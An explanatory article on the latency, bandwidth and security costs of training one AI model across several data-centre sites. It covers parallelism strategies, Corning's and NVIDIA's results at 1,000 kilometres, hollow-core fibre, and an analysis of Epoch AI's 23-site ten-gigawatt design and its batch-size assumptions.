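# Latency and security as constraints on training AI models across several sites

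## What training across several sites involves

Multi-site training means training one AI model on chips at two or more data-centre campuses connected by optical fibre. The practice is recent. Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,000 chips in one building and spread the more than 100,000 chips used for Llama 4 over several buildings, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study of Meta's own training runs. Microsoft has since linked a campus in Wisconsin to one in Atlanta so that both can work on the same training job. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* gives the distance as roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres).

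Training a model across several sites adds delay and security risk. A signal takes longer to cross five states than to cross a machine hall, and chips that wait for data do no useful work. Extra campuses, and the cables between them, also give a thief or saboteur more places to attack. Judging whether these two problems are large enough to decide what companies build requires defining some terms.

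### One training step

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Training improves the weights in many small steps. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online book about training on many chips, breaks each step into three operations. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they compute the gradients, which measure how much the prediction error would change if each weight moved slightly. Then they shift every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

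Developers measure a batch in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Recent training runs use roughly 4 million to 60 million tokens per batch. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, so it updated the model's weights roughly 230,000 times.

One chip would take far too long to do this, so many chips share each batch. Suppose two equal sites each hold a complete copy of the model, and the batch is 60 million tokens. Each site runs forward and backward passes on 30 million tokens. Their gradients differ because they processed different text. The sites synchronise by exchanging these gradients, then average them. Both apply the averaged gradients to the same old weights, end up with identical new weights, and start on the next batch. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one site had processed the whole batch.

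The exchange is the weak point. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of the company's cloud business, says that when any part of the process runs slowly, the rest of the chips sit idle until it finishes.

### Latency and bandwidth

How long an exchange takes depends on the link's latency and bandwidth. Latency is the time data takes to travel from one site to the other, and bandwidth is the amount of data that can arrive per second. Adding capacity raises bandwidth but does not reduce latency, just as adding lanes to a motorway lets more lorries arrive per hour but does not shorten each trip.

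Light takes about 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel through a kilometre of fibre, the figure used in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* Between Wisconsin and Atlanta, latency is at least 5.6 milliseconds each way, and more in practice because cables do not follow straight lines. Epoch AI's example for bandwidth is MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic that carries 200 terabits (trillions of bits) per second. A company can buy more bandwidth by putting more fibre into use, but it cannot reduce latency below the limit set by distance.

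Long links usually have less capacity than the machines at either end could fill. Engineers call the ratio oversubscription. At 8:1, the link carries an eighth of what the machines behind it could send. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives about 4.5:1 as the typical ratio for the connection between the network inside a building and the layer of switches that joins buildings. Total capacity can still be large. Meta cites 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions, 80 to 240 times the capacity of MAREA.

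### Ways of dividing the work

The two-site example used data parallelism, in which each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different data. An all-reduce operation combines the gradients by adding them up across all the groups and giving each group the total.

A simple program would finish the backward pass and then run the all-reduce while the chips sit idle. Overlapping the two avoids most of this idle time. The backward pass works from the model's last layer to its first, so the network can send the last layer's gradients while the chips compute the rest. With perfect overlap, a step takes the computing time or the communication time, whichever is longer, instead of their sum. Real systems fall slightly short of this because the first layer's gradients are ready last, when no computation is left to overlap with sending them.

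A short formula shows when communication stays hidden. In data parallelism the amount of data to exchange depends on the number of weights, whatever the size of the batch, while the computing grows with the batch. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), derives the condition

B / X > C / W

where B is the number of tokens in the batch, X the number of chips sharing it, C the operations a chip performs per second and W the bytes it can exchange per second. For one of Google's chips, the TPU v5p, each chip needs at least 850 tokens of every batch when it uses all its network connections. A batch of 40 million tokens can therefore occupy about 47,000 such chips before the network sets the pace.

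Enlarging the batch lengthens the computing part of each step, so the delay between sites matters less, but this is useful only up to the critical batch size. Averaging over more text makes the gradients less noisy, and once they are nearly noise-free, further text in the same step adds very little. Li and colleagues put this point at tens of millions of tokens for recent large models; Epoch AI, following research from 2025, expects it to grow roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. If the batch cannot grow, adding chips shortens the computing part of each step while the signal between sites takes as long as before, so the delay takes up a larger share of each step in bigger runs.

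Other ways of dividing the work split the model itself, which becomes necessary when it does not fit in one chip's memory. In pipeline parallelism, different groups of chips hold different layers. Each group computes its layers and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the next group, and gradients later travel in the opposite direction. To keep the later groups from idling while the early ones work, developers cut the batch into microbatches and feed them through in sequence. Neighbouring groups must then exchange data for every microbatch, whereas data parallelism in its usual form needs only two rounds of exchange for each layer in a step.

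Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside a single layer across chips. The chips must combine partial results before and after each block of computation, and the next computation cannot start until they have. How To Scale Your Model describes these exchanges as lying on the critical path, so any delay in them delays the whole step. This makes tensor parallelism poorly suited to long-distance links between sites.

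Large runs combine all of these. Li and colleagues describe how Meta trained Llama 4 with data parallelism between buildings, pipeline parallelism between "zones" (large blocks of chips inside a building), and tensor parallelism within a zone, where the network is fastest.

Mixture-of-experts models produce much more traffic between sites for each unit of computing than ordinary "dense" models do. They contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. According to Epoch AI, Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion weights, of which 288 billion are active at a time. The amount of computing scales with the active weights, about a seventh of the total, but two sites that each hold a copy of the model must synchronize all 2 trillion.

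### Buildings, campuses and regions

News reports and technical papers use "multi-data-centre" for distances that differ by a factor of a thousand. The industry's newer term, "scale-across", is no more precise. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* contrasts it with scale-up networks, which connect chips within one tightly integrated system, and scale-out networks, which connect those systems within a data centre. Scale-across therefore covers any connection between data centres, whether they are in neighbouring buildings or different parts of the country.

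| Arrangement | Distance | One-way delay at 5 µs per km | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings on one campus | up to a few km | up to about 25 µs | Meta's Prometheus, Ohio |
| Separate campuses in one area | tens of km, up to about 100 | 50 to 500 µs | WhiteFiber, 83 km |
| Separate regions | hundreds or thousands of km | about 1 ms and up | Microsoft, Wisconsin to Atlanta |

Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is a large example of the smallest of these arrangements. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Prometheus*, report hundreds of thousands of chips in several linked buildings that function as one machine, and Meta plans to reach about a million. "Site" here means a whole campus, so Prometheus counts as one site. *Scale-across AI*, a case study by the network vendor DriveNets, describes the 83-kilometre link that the cloud company WhiteFiber used to join two data centres into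 one cluster.

Moving from neighbouring campuses to separate regions increases oversubscription as well as delay. Li and colleagues give oversubscription of roughly 3:1 to 8:1 between buildings in the same region, and worse than 8:1 between regions. A result from one distance is therefore weak evidence about another. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 among models trained across several data centres, but notes that neither company has published the distances. Epoch AI reports that the buildings used for the later Gemini 2.5 were close together. These reports do not show that any of these models was trained over a thousand kilometres. Academic definitions are also broad. *PowerScale* (2026) uses "geo-distributed" for training that may span cities, states or continents.

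### One developer or many participants

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two practices that policy writers often confuse. In what they call distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips in many places, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many parties contribute machines, often over the ordinary internet, and no single organisation is in control. Their example is INTELLECT-1, which volunteers and companies trained on several continents, using machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

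Companies that link their own campuses face a much easier problem than volunteer projects do. *Agora* (2026), which proposes a system for open training over the internet, lists what conventional training assumes: a fast network of known layout, chips of the same kind, and a stable pool of hardware that belongs to the operator and fails only occasionally. None of these is guaranteed in an open network of strangers. A company with two campuses and its own fibre keeps nearly all of them and loses mainly the short distances between machines. It also knows who has access to the machines, which matters for security. The volunteer projects are still useful evidence of how little communication training can get by with.

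### Extra cost and binding constraints

Latency also slows training at a single site. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the speed of light as a key bottleneck even inside the Atlanta campus, where the company built on two storeys partly to shorten the cables between racks. Single-site runs lose time for other reasons too. Lee and colleagues report a goodput of just over 85 per cent for pre-training on Prometheus. Goodput is roughly the share of the machine's time that goes into useful progress, and pre-training is the main phase of training on large amounts of text. Interruptions came about once per 47,000 chip-hours, which would mean one every 28 minutes on a job of 100,000 chips. A developer with one campus still has to keep intruders and dishonest employees away from the weights.

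The relevant figure is the time, money or risk that a multi-site run adds compared with the same run at one site, not the total it spends on delay and protection. Epoch AI, for example, takes a 100-day run at a single site as the baseline and asks whether splitting the run can add less than five days.

Power is the usual reason for splitting a run. Li and colleagues report that grids cannot supply enough of it in one place for the largest jobs. Microsoft also gave land and power as its reason for building so far from Wisconsin.

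If no campus can host a run of a given size this year, the single-site alternative is a smaller run, or the same run later. Compared with either, losing a few per cent of time by training across several sites may be a minor drawback.

Latency or security can also add costs without being a binding constraint. A constraint is binding if relaxing it would change how large a run is, where it happens or when it finishes. Suppose a company had fibre with no delay at all. Latency is binding if the company would then choose smaller sites much further apart, but not if it would still build the same campuses in the same places and finish at about the same time. The same test works for security if we suppose free and perfect protection at every site. Spending on security can be a misleading guide to whether it is binding, because a developer that rejects a distant campus as impossible to protect spends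 nothing on protecting it.

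## How distance adds time to a training step

Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, a study from the fibre manufacturer Corning, combine bandwidth and latency in one formula for the time that a message takes between two sites:

T = M / W + D / v

Here M is the message size, W is the link bandwidth, D is the distance and v is the signal speed, about 200,000 kilometres per second in ordinary fibre. The first term is the time needed to feed the message into the link, and the second is the travel time.

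A message takes 5 milliseconds to travel along a 1,000-kilometre link. If the link carries 100 gigabytes per second, the main bandwidth setting in the Corning study, a 100-megabyte message needs another 1 millisecond to enter it and a 1-megabyte message needs 0.01 milliseconds, so distance accounts for most of the total time for both. The complete gradients of a model with 175 billion weights, at two bytes each, come to 350 gigabytes and take 3.5 seconds to send, so an extra 5 milliseconds hardly matters.

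Software cuts the gradients into pieces, typically of 1 to 100 megabytes, so that sending can overlap with computing. The time that distance adds then depends on whether the pieces are sent back to back. If a site sends 3,500 pieces of 100 megabytes this way, the last one arrives after 3.505 seconds. If it waits for each piece to arrive before sending the next, each piece takes 6 milliseconds and the whole set takes 21 seconds. Sending the same data over the same link in 1-megabyte pieces, and waiting for each to arrive, takes 29 minutes.

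Network equipment can cause this kind of waiting unintentionally. Dmitry Shokarev of Juniper, which sells routers for such links, sent data between a few machines through a 50-kilometre spool of fibre (*Training over 50km 800GE Links with PTX Routers*, 2025). The signal took 245 microseconds each way, and the routers and the time spent feeding in packets contributed less than 3 per cent of the delay. But each connection between two network cards allowed only about 512 packets in transit at once. After sending that many, the card had to wait for the first acknowledgement, which came back after 490 microseconds. One connection therefore carried about 32 gigabits per second on a card built for 400.

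Shokarev got close to the full rate by opening at least 16 parallel connections and enlarging the memory buffers at both ends to 128 megabytes. With the same packet limit and a round trip of 21 milliseconds, each connection would carry less than 1 gigabit per second, so filling one card would take nearly 500 of them. The test ran an all-reduce benchmark on four chips and did not train a model. It supports only the narrow conclusion that delay can leave bandwidth a company has already paid for unused, and that careful settings can recover it over 50 kilometres.

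### Exchanges that have to wait for one another

Suppose a training step takes t seconds at a single site, a round trip between two sites takes R seconds, and the step contains k exchanges that must happen one after another. If the chips cannot do anything useful in the meantime, the step takes

t + k × R

NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between data centres in Chicago and in Ashburn, Virginia. If a training step takes 5 seconds before any exchange between the sites, one exchange lengthens it to 5.021 seconds, an increase of 0.4 per cent. A thousand exchanges in sequence over the same distance lengthen it to 26 seconds, about five times as long.

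Five seconds is a realistic length for a training step. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports 8 to 10.3 seconds per step for a language model with 340 billion weights. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) reports 7.5 seconds for a mixture-of-experts model with 505 billion weights, trained on 384 of Huawei's Ascend cards. Epoch AI's hypothetical run across 23 sites has steps of 4.8 seconds.

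The number of sequential exchanges, k, depends on how the developer divides the work. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that data parallelism needs only one synchronisation per step. One layer's gradients do not depend on the other site's gradients for another layer, so all the gradients can travel through the fibre at the same time, and k can be as low as 1.

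If two sites each hold half of a pipeline, every microbatch crosses the link between them, but a site can send the next one before the previous one arrives. With a good schedule, the delay therefore adds about one round trip to each step, regardless of the number of microbatches.

Tensor parallelism requires an exchange after each of a layer's two matrix multiplications, in both the forward and the backward pass. That makes 4 exchanges per layer, which must happen in a fixed order. Nemotron-4 has 96 layers, so it needs 384 exchanges. At 21 milliseconds each, the exchanges for a single microbatch would add about 8 seconds, roughly doubling the step.

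Expert parallelism, in which different chips hold different experts of a mixture-of-experts model, also requires communication in every layer, because the chips must send each token to its chosen experts and then collect the results. This takes substantial time even on a local network. In the run that *HyperParallel-FSDP* describes, which used no long links, sending tokens to experts took 19.5 per cent of the step, and chips spent 31.4 per cent of the step on communication that did not overlap with computing.

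Developers therefore keep tensor and expert parallelism inside a site and run only data or pipeline parallelism between sites. NVIDIA's engineers recommend this, and *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) reports that production systems commonly place full copies of the model at different data centres.

### Two results at 1,000 kilometres

Two published results for training across about 1,000 kilometres seem to contradict each other. Papavasileiou and colleagues simulated data-parallel training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on two sites. Training was about 26 times slower with the sites 1,000 kilometres apart than with them 300 metres apart on NVIDIA's H100 chips, and about 4 times slower on the older A100. They conclude that the best distance between two sites is 10 to 100 kilometres. In 2025, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B on two sites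 about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept more than 96 per cent of the throughput of a single site with the same number of chips.

| | Corning's simulation | NVIDIA's run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | Nemotron-4, 340 billion weights |
| Chips | 8,192 | 3,072 |
| Round trip | 10 ms, from the formula | 21 ms, measured |
| Exchange between sites | a separate all-reduce for each layer | totals from each site, in chunks that overlap with computing |
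| Training time against one site | about 26 times (H100), 4 times (A100) | up to 4 per cent more |

The real run did far better even though its signals took twice as long. (At 5 microseconds per kilometre, a 21-millisecond round trip corresponds to 2,100 kilometres of fibre each way, so either the cable took a long detour or equipment along the route added delay.)

Much of the difference comes from how the sites exchange gradients. The simulated sites run a separate, synchronous all-reduce for every layer. The Corning researchers leave combining the gradients of several layers into one message to future work. Chips can keep computing during an exchange, but two results in the study suggest that this hides little of the delay over long distances. Doubling the bandwidth, in a smaller 256-chip set-up, improved the overlap of computing and communication by at most 0.66 per cent. Replacing ordinary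 fibre with a type that carries signals in a third less time also cut the slowdown on H100 chips by about a third, from 26-fold to 17-fold, as would be expected if the run spent nearly all of its time waiting for signals.

NVIDIA's engineers avoided this with a three-stage method they call a hierarchical all-reduce. Suppose each site holds 16 copies of the model. First, the copies at each site add up their gradients so that each ends up with the site's total for a different sixteenth of the weights. Next, each copy swaps its total with its counterpart at the other site and adds the two. Finally, the copies at each site share these sums until every copy has the full set. Only the second stage uses the long link, and each site sends its gradient total across once instead of once for every copy.

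They also cut the traffic between sites into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing or exchanging data locally. This overlap is a more important difference than the hierarchy. The hierarchy explains NVIDIA's good result better than Corning's bad one, because the simulation treats each site as a single machine and so leaves out any wasteful traffic between individual chips.

The share of time lost to distance also depends on how long a step takes. Nemotron-4's original single-site training took 10.3 seconds per step on 3,072 chips. NVIDIA does not give the step length for the two-site test, but its chips ran at a higher share of their peak speed (51 per cent at one site, against 42 per cent in the original run), so the same batch would have taken about 8.5 seconds. A loss of just under 4 per cent would then be up to a third of a second, or about 16 round trips. Data parallelism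 needs only one round trip, and NVIDIA does not say how much of the rest came from delay, limited bandwidth or other overheads. If the two sites had stopped and waited for each of the 96 layers, they would have lost 2 seconds per step, or roughly a quarter.

So waiting once per layer, in steps as long as NVIDIA's, would produce far less than a 26-fold slowdown. The simulation must involve much shorter steps or many more waits, but a reader cannot tell which, because Papavasileiou and colleagues state neither the batch size nor the step time.

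The study's two headline slowdowns at 1,000 kilometres, 26-fold for the H100 and 4-fold for the A100, are also hard to reconcile. The H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as the A100 on the peak speeds that the study uses, so at 300 metres, where nearly all communication overlaps with computing, an H100 step should take a little under a third as long. Applying the two slowdowns to those step times would make an H100 step about twice as long as an A100 step at 1,000 kilometres, over the same link. Faster chips cannot cause that, and according to the study, H100 clusters still finish each step sooner. Distance does slow faster chips proportionally more, but the multipliers are rough.

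Both companies had a commercial interest in their results. Corning makes fibre, including the faster kind whose benefits the study set out to measure. NVIDIA makes the chips, and it published its result to announce a new release of its training software. NVIDIA's figure is still the stronger evidence of what is possible, because a real run at 96 per cent shows that a distance of 1,000 kilometres does not have to slow training severely. It is unclear how far the result extends, because NVIDIA tested one ordinary dense model on 3,072 chips, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands in Meta's Prometheus, and did not publish the bandwidth of the link.

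Academic work suggests that training performance across sites depends partly on the link and the software. Deng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *JEEVES*, found that existing ways of dividing the work perform poorly when the connection between data centres has both limited bandwidth and high latency, and they propose a better schedule for pipeline parallelism. Corning's advice to stay within 100 kilometres is best read as advice for software that synchronises layer by layer, which a developer who can rewrite the software does not have to follow.

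### Faster chips and larger models

Delay takes up a share of each step equal to roughly k × R / t, where k is the number of exchanges per step, R is the delay per exchange and t is the length of the step. Faster chips reduce t but not R, so the share grows. If a chip three times as fast shortens a 5-second step to 1.7 seconds, a single 21-millisecond exchange takes up 1.3 per cent of the step instead of 0.4 per cent. The shorter step also leaves less computing time during which the exchange can run. This is why delay slowed the simulated H100 cluster more than the A100 cluster, even if the study overstates the difference.

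Adding chips while keeping the batch size fixed also shortens the step. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that the step time for a model with 530 billion weights fell from 60.1 seconds on 280 servers to 44.4 seconds on 420.

A larger batch offsets this. When NVIDIA doubled the batch and went from 1,536 to 3,072 chips in the original Nemotron-4 run, the step stayed at 10.3 seconds. When it doubled the chips again but increased the batch by only 50%, the step fell to 8 seconds.

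Distance tends to add less time to a training step when the model is larger, because each layer takes longer to compute, which leaves more time for the previous layer's gradients to reach the other site. Larger models also have more gradient data to send, but this increases only the bandwidth term of the formula, not the distance term. In Corning's simulations, the version of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights overlapped more of its communication with computation than the version with 13 billion, and Papavasileiou and colleagues infer that the largest models may be the easiest to spread over several sites.

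They qualify this for large runs, which combine data parallelism with other methods. The more chips share one copy of the model, the smaller the slice of the gradients each chip holds, and the smaller the messages it sends. By the formula above, at 100 gigabytes per second, travel time starts to dominate at 200 kilometres for a 100-megabyte message but at 2 kilometres for a 1-megabyte message. Splitting a model more finely therefore makes latency matter more, unless the software sends many of the small messages at once.

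### What hollow-core fibre gains

The only way to shorten R without moving the sites or straightening the cable is to make the signal travel faster. Glass slows light by about a third. Hollow-core fibre instead carries light through an air-filled channel, where it travels at nearly its vacuum speed. Thin glass tubes around the channel reflect the light back inwards. Saber and Jiang (2026), in *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks*, put the reduction in delay at 1.55 microseconds per kilometre, or 31 per cent. This allows two sites to be about 45 per cent farther apart with the same delay.

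Hollow-core fibre saves very little time in a well-organised run over a long distance. Cutting 31 per cent from a 21-millisecond round trip saves 6.5 milliseconds, or 0.13 per cent of a 5-second step with one exchange. In a badly organised run, with a thousand exchanges in sequence, the step would fall from 26 seconds to 19.5, which is a large saving but still leaves the step far slower than 5 seconds. Papavasileiou and colleagues found the gain largest at distances of 10 to 100 kilometres, where hollow-core fibre raised the overlap of computing and communication by up to 25 per cent. At shorter distances the simulated chips can keep computing during the delay with either kind of fibre, and at much longer distances they mostly sit idle with either.

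It is unclear whether such gains appear in practice. Saber and Jiang, who work for the network supplier Huawei, write that lower delay improves training throughput, but they do not measure a training run. *Beyond Silica Assumptions* (2026) lists the synchronisation phases of AI training among the most valuable uses for the fibre, but describes the idea that network planners can turn the lower delay into an advantage on real traffic as an untested hypothesis.

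Hollow-core fibre already works. According to Saber and Jiang, Microsoft had more than 1,200 kilometres carrying live traffic and was aiming for 15,000 by late 2026, while Amazon's cloud business used it at five to ten sites to connect neighbouring data centres. The best hollow-core fibres now lose less light per kilometre than ordinary glass. Supply limits their use more than the technology does. Manufacturers are trying to expand production from tens of thousands of kilometres of strand a year to hundreds of thousands. A single 1,000-kilometre cable with 120 pairs of strands, the number Epoch AI allows for a link of 6 petabits per second, would use 240,000 kilometres of strand. For now, hollow-core fibre suits short links between neighbouring campuses better than routes between regions.

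### The latency wall

Latency also limits training inside a single site, though at a much larger scale than any run so far. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated the size at which this limit, which it called the latency wall, would stop a run. The calculation comes from *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024).

It starts from the 4 exchanges per layer that tensor parallelism requires. No exchange can be instantaneous. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that an A100 chip takes at least 4.5 microseconds to multiply even very small matrices, and they allowed 9 microseconds for a multiplication together with the communication that follows it. For a model with 120 layers the shortest possible step is then

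4 × 120 × 9 microseconds = 4.3 milliseconds

however many chips take part. The number of steps depends on the amount of text. Epoch AI assumed 20 tokens per weight, a rule of thumb from earlier research on the most efficient use of computing power, and batches of 4 million tokens. A larger model needs more text and therefore more steps, and at some size even the shortest possible steps no longer fit into the time available. For a run of three months, Epoch AI put that size at 400 trillion weights, which corresponds to about 2 × 10³¹ arithmetic operations in total. The largest run known at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵.

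When bandwidth limits a training run, buying more chips still speeds it up, though less efficiently, because the extra chips bring more network connections. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that extra chips bring no speed-up when latency is the limit.

The estimate is out of date, mostly because it assumed a batch of 4 million tokens. Other things being equal, the size of the largest feasible run grows with the square of the batch size. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from the same year, assumed batches of 60 million tokens but also slower exchanges, and gave a range of 2 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³². By October 2025 Epoch AI was extrapolating to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a run with a very large amount of text. With that figure, the limit rises by several orders of magnitude and does not constrain runs of today's size.

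The same arithmetic gives limits for two sites with a 21-millisecond round trip. With tensor parallelism between them, each exchange would take 21 milliseconds instead of 9 microseconds, and on the 2024 assumptions the largest model a developer could train in three months would shrink from 400 trillion weights to about 170 billion, half the size of Nemotron-4. With data parallelism between the sites, the shortest possible step grows only from 4.3 to about 25 milliseconds. That limits a training run to roughly 5 × 10²⁹ operations, about a thousand times what Epoch AI's 2025 figures imply for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run known at that point. Batches of 60 million tokens would raise the limit by a factor of more than 200.

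## The calculation for a ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites

In October 2025 Epoch AI calculated whether a company could train one model across 23 sites in the eastern United States, using a total of 10 gigawatts of power. Because no single American power plant has that much capacity, Epoch AI's hypothetical design puts a data centre beside each of 23 under-used gas power plants with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects the sites with a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre. The plants are examples, and Epoch AI does not expect their operators to give up so much capacity.

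Epoch AI concluded that distance would add at most five days to a 100-day run. This estimate depends heavily on the batch size, which is about 17 times larger than the one DeepSeek used for its V3 model.

### The length of a step

The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The run therefore needs about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times as many as Grok 4's training took. Ten gigawatts can power about 51,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 3.7 million chips in total. At 30 per cent of their peak speed, the chips would finish the run in 100 days.

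Epoch AI meant this as a stress test. In practice, a developer would probably spend much of the computing power on generating synthetic text and on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which are easier to spread across sites than pre-training.

The length of a step follows from the batch size, which Epoch AI sets at 1.1 billion tokens:

2,000 trillion tokens / 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million steps

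100 days / 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step

Epoch AI then allows synchronisation to take up to 5 per cent of the computing time, or about 250 milliseconds per step. Even if the chips were idle while the sites exchanged gradients, the run would take no more than 105 days.

### Adding up gradients around a ring

Each site holds a full copy of the model, so the sites need an all-reduce at every step. Epoch AI's calculation uses a bidirectional ring, in which data flows both ways at once.

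Take four sites, A, B, C and D, each linked to its two neighbours, with D linked back to A. The software cuts the gradients into four equal parts. The first part takes three rounds:

1. A sends its numbers to B, and D sends its numbers to C. B now holds the sum for A and B, and C holds the sum for C and D.
2. B and C swap their sums. Both now hold the total for all four sites.
3. B sends the total to A, and C sends it to D.

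This uses three of the four links, once in each direction, and leaves the link between D and A idle. The other three parts follow the same pattern at the same time, each shifted one site further around the ring. So in every round, each link carries a quarter of the gradients in each direction. After three rounds, each link has carried three quarters of the gradients each way.

With n sites there are n − 1 rounds, and in each round a link carries one nth of the gradients across one nth of the ring. If G is the size of the gradients, W the bandwidth of each link in each direction, D the length of the ring and v the speed of the signal, the exchange takes

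T = (n − 1)/n × (G / W + D / v)

The delay is therefore at most the time of one trip around the ring. A simpler ring that passes data in only one direction needs six rounds for four sites, which roughly doubles the delay.

In Epoch AI's design, a trip around 4,800 kilometres of fibre takes 24 milliseconds, and the switches add less than a millisecond. Gradients for 72 trillion weights at 16 bits each come to about 1.1 petabits, which take about 190 milliseconds to send at 6 petabits per second. The total is about 215 milliseconds, or 4.5 per cent of a 4.8-second step. Bandwidth accounts for nearly nine tenths of that time, and distance for almost all the rest.

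Six petabits per second is well below the capacity that Meta cites between a pair of its regions.

### The price of the network

Epoch AI estimates that laying cable underground costs about $53,000 per kilometre. Each link needs about 120 pairs of fibre, which add $6,700 per kilometre. Together these cost about $290 million for the whole ring. Each site also needs about 240 switches at roughly $20,000 each, or $120 million across all sites.

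| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fibre network | $410 million |
| Building the 23 data centres | $90 billion |
| Server racks | $150 billion |

The network costs less than half of one per cent as much as construction. More bandwidth would also be cheap by this estimate. Digging accounts for most of the cost of the fibre, so a second set of 120 fibre pairs in the same trench would add only about $32 million.

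Epoch AI's estimate, however, lists no cost for transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. Each of the 23 links would have 120 fibre pairs with 64 channels per pair, and every channel needs a transceiver at both ends, so the network would need about 350,000 of them. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would add $3.5 billion and make the network almost ten times as expensive. The network would still cost about 4 per cent as much as construction, so Epoch AI's conclusion that it is affordable holds.

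If the racks last five years, each day of their use costs about $80 million, so a five-day delay wastes about $400 million, as much as the whole network costs in Epoch AI's estimate.

### Where the batch size comes from

Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025). For that paper, researchers at the chip company Cerebras trained hundreds of small language models and found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. One of their largest test runs used about 100 billion tokens, and Epoch AI's run would use about 20,000 times as many.

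Small changes in the fitted curve matter when extrapolating this far. In the formula from Bergsma and colleagues, the critical batch size is proportional to the number of tokens raised to a power, which they estimate at 0.46 to 0.53 depending on which runs they include. When the number of tokens grows by a factor of 20,000, that range alone changes the predicted batch size by a factor of two.

The word "critical" also needs care. Bergsma and colleagues define it through the number of tokens needed to reach a given quality:

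D = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

D_min is the smallest number of tokens that can reach that quality, B is the batch size and B_crit is the critical batch size. A run at the critical batch size needs twice D_min. By this formula, Epoch AI's 2,000 trillion tokens would produce a model no better than one trained on 1,000 trillion tokens in much smaller batches.

Epoch AI's 5 per cent does not include this waste, because it compares the 23 sites with a single site that uses the same batch, when a developer with one site could choose a smaller batch. Suppose both developers cut the batch to a fifth of its size, 220 million tokens. By the formula, the run then needs 1,200 trillion tokens instead of 2,000 trillion, and each step takes 0.95 seconds of computing. The single site finishes in 60 days. The 23 sites need about 74 days if none of the exchange overlaps with computing, because the 215 milliseconds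 are now added to a much shorter step. Distance adds 23 per cent to the training time, yet the run finishes a month sooner than in Epoch AI's version. The 5 per cent is therefore low partly because the batch is wastefully large.

But the formula may not apply to current practice. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* under the schedule that many developers now use, which keeps the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) constant for most of the run. Training with small batches took less text to reach a modest quality, as the formula predicts, but beyond a certain quality larger batches took less. The most efficient batch size also rose as training went on. If this holds for very large runs, a large batch wastes less text than the formula implies. Their models had at most a billion weights and their largest batch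 was 7.5 million tokens, so these results also come from a much smaller scale than Epoch AI's.

Researchers have also fitted formulas for the optimal batch size, the one that gives the best model for a fixed amount of text. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, lists several. For 2,000 trillion tokens they give very different answers:

- Schaipp's own formula and an earlier one, both fitted to the same large collection of runs, give about 300 million tokens.
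- A 2024 formula from DeepSeek gives 2.9 billion.
- The formula from Bergsma and colleagues gives 45 million if each text sequence has 2,048 tokens, and 180 million if it has 8,192.

The fits also depend heavily on which runs are included. Schaipp fitted one simple formula to all the runs in the collection, then again without the largest ones. Extended to 2,000 trillion tokens, the first fit gives a batch of about 400 million tokens and the second about 90 million. But near the optimum, a developer can vary the batch over roughly a fourfold range and waste at most 5 per cent of the computing.

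### Larger batches since 2025

Real training runs have moved towards larger batches since Epoch AI published its design. DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens with batches of up to 94.4 million, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe training a model on 17 trillion tokens. They started with batches of about 100 million tokens and raised them to 134 million after the first 4.9 trillion, to use the hardware better. The training error showed no sudden spikes.

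Both teams used Muon as their optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Bergsma and colleagues instead used AdamW in their experiments. AdamW scales the change to each weight separately, while Muon treats a whole matrix of weights as a unit and evens out the update across the matrix's directions.

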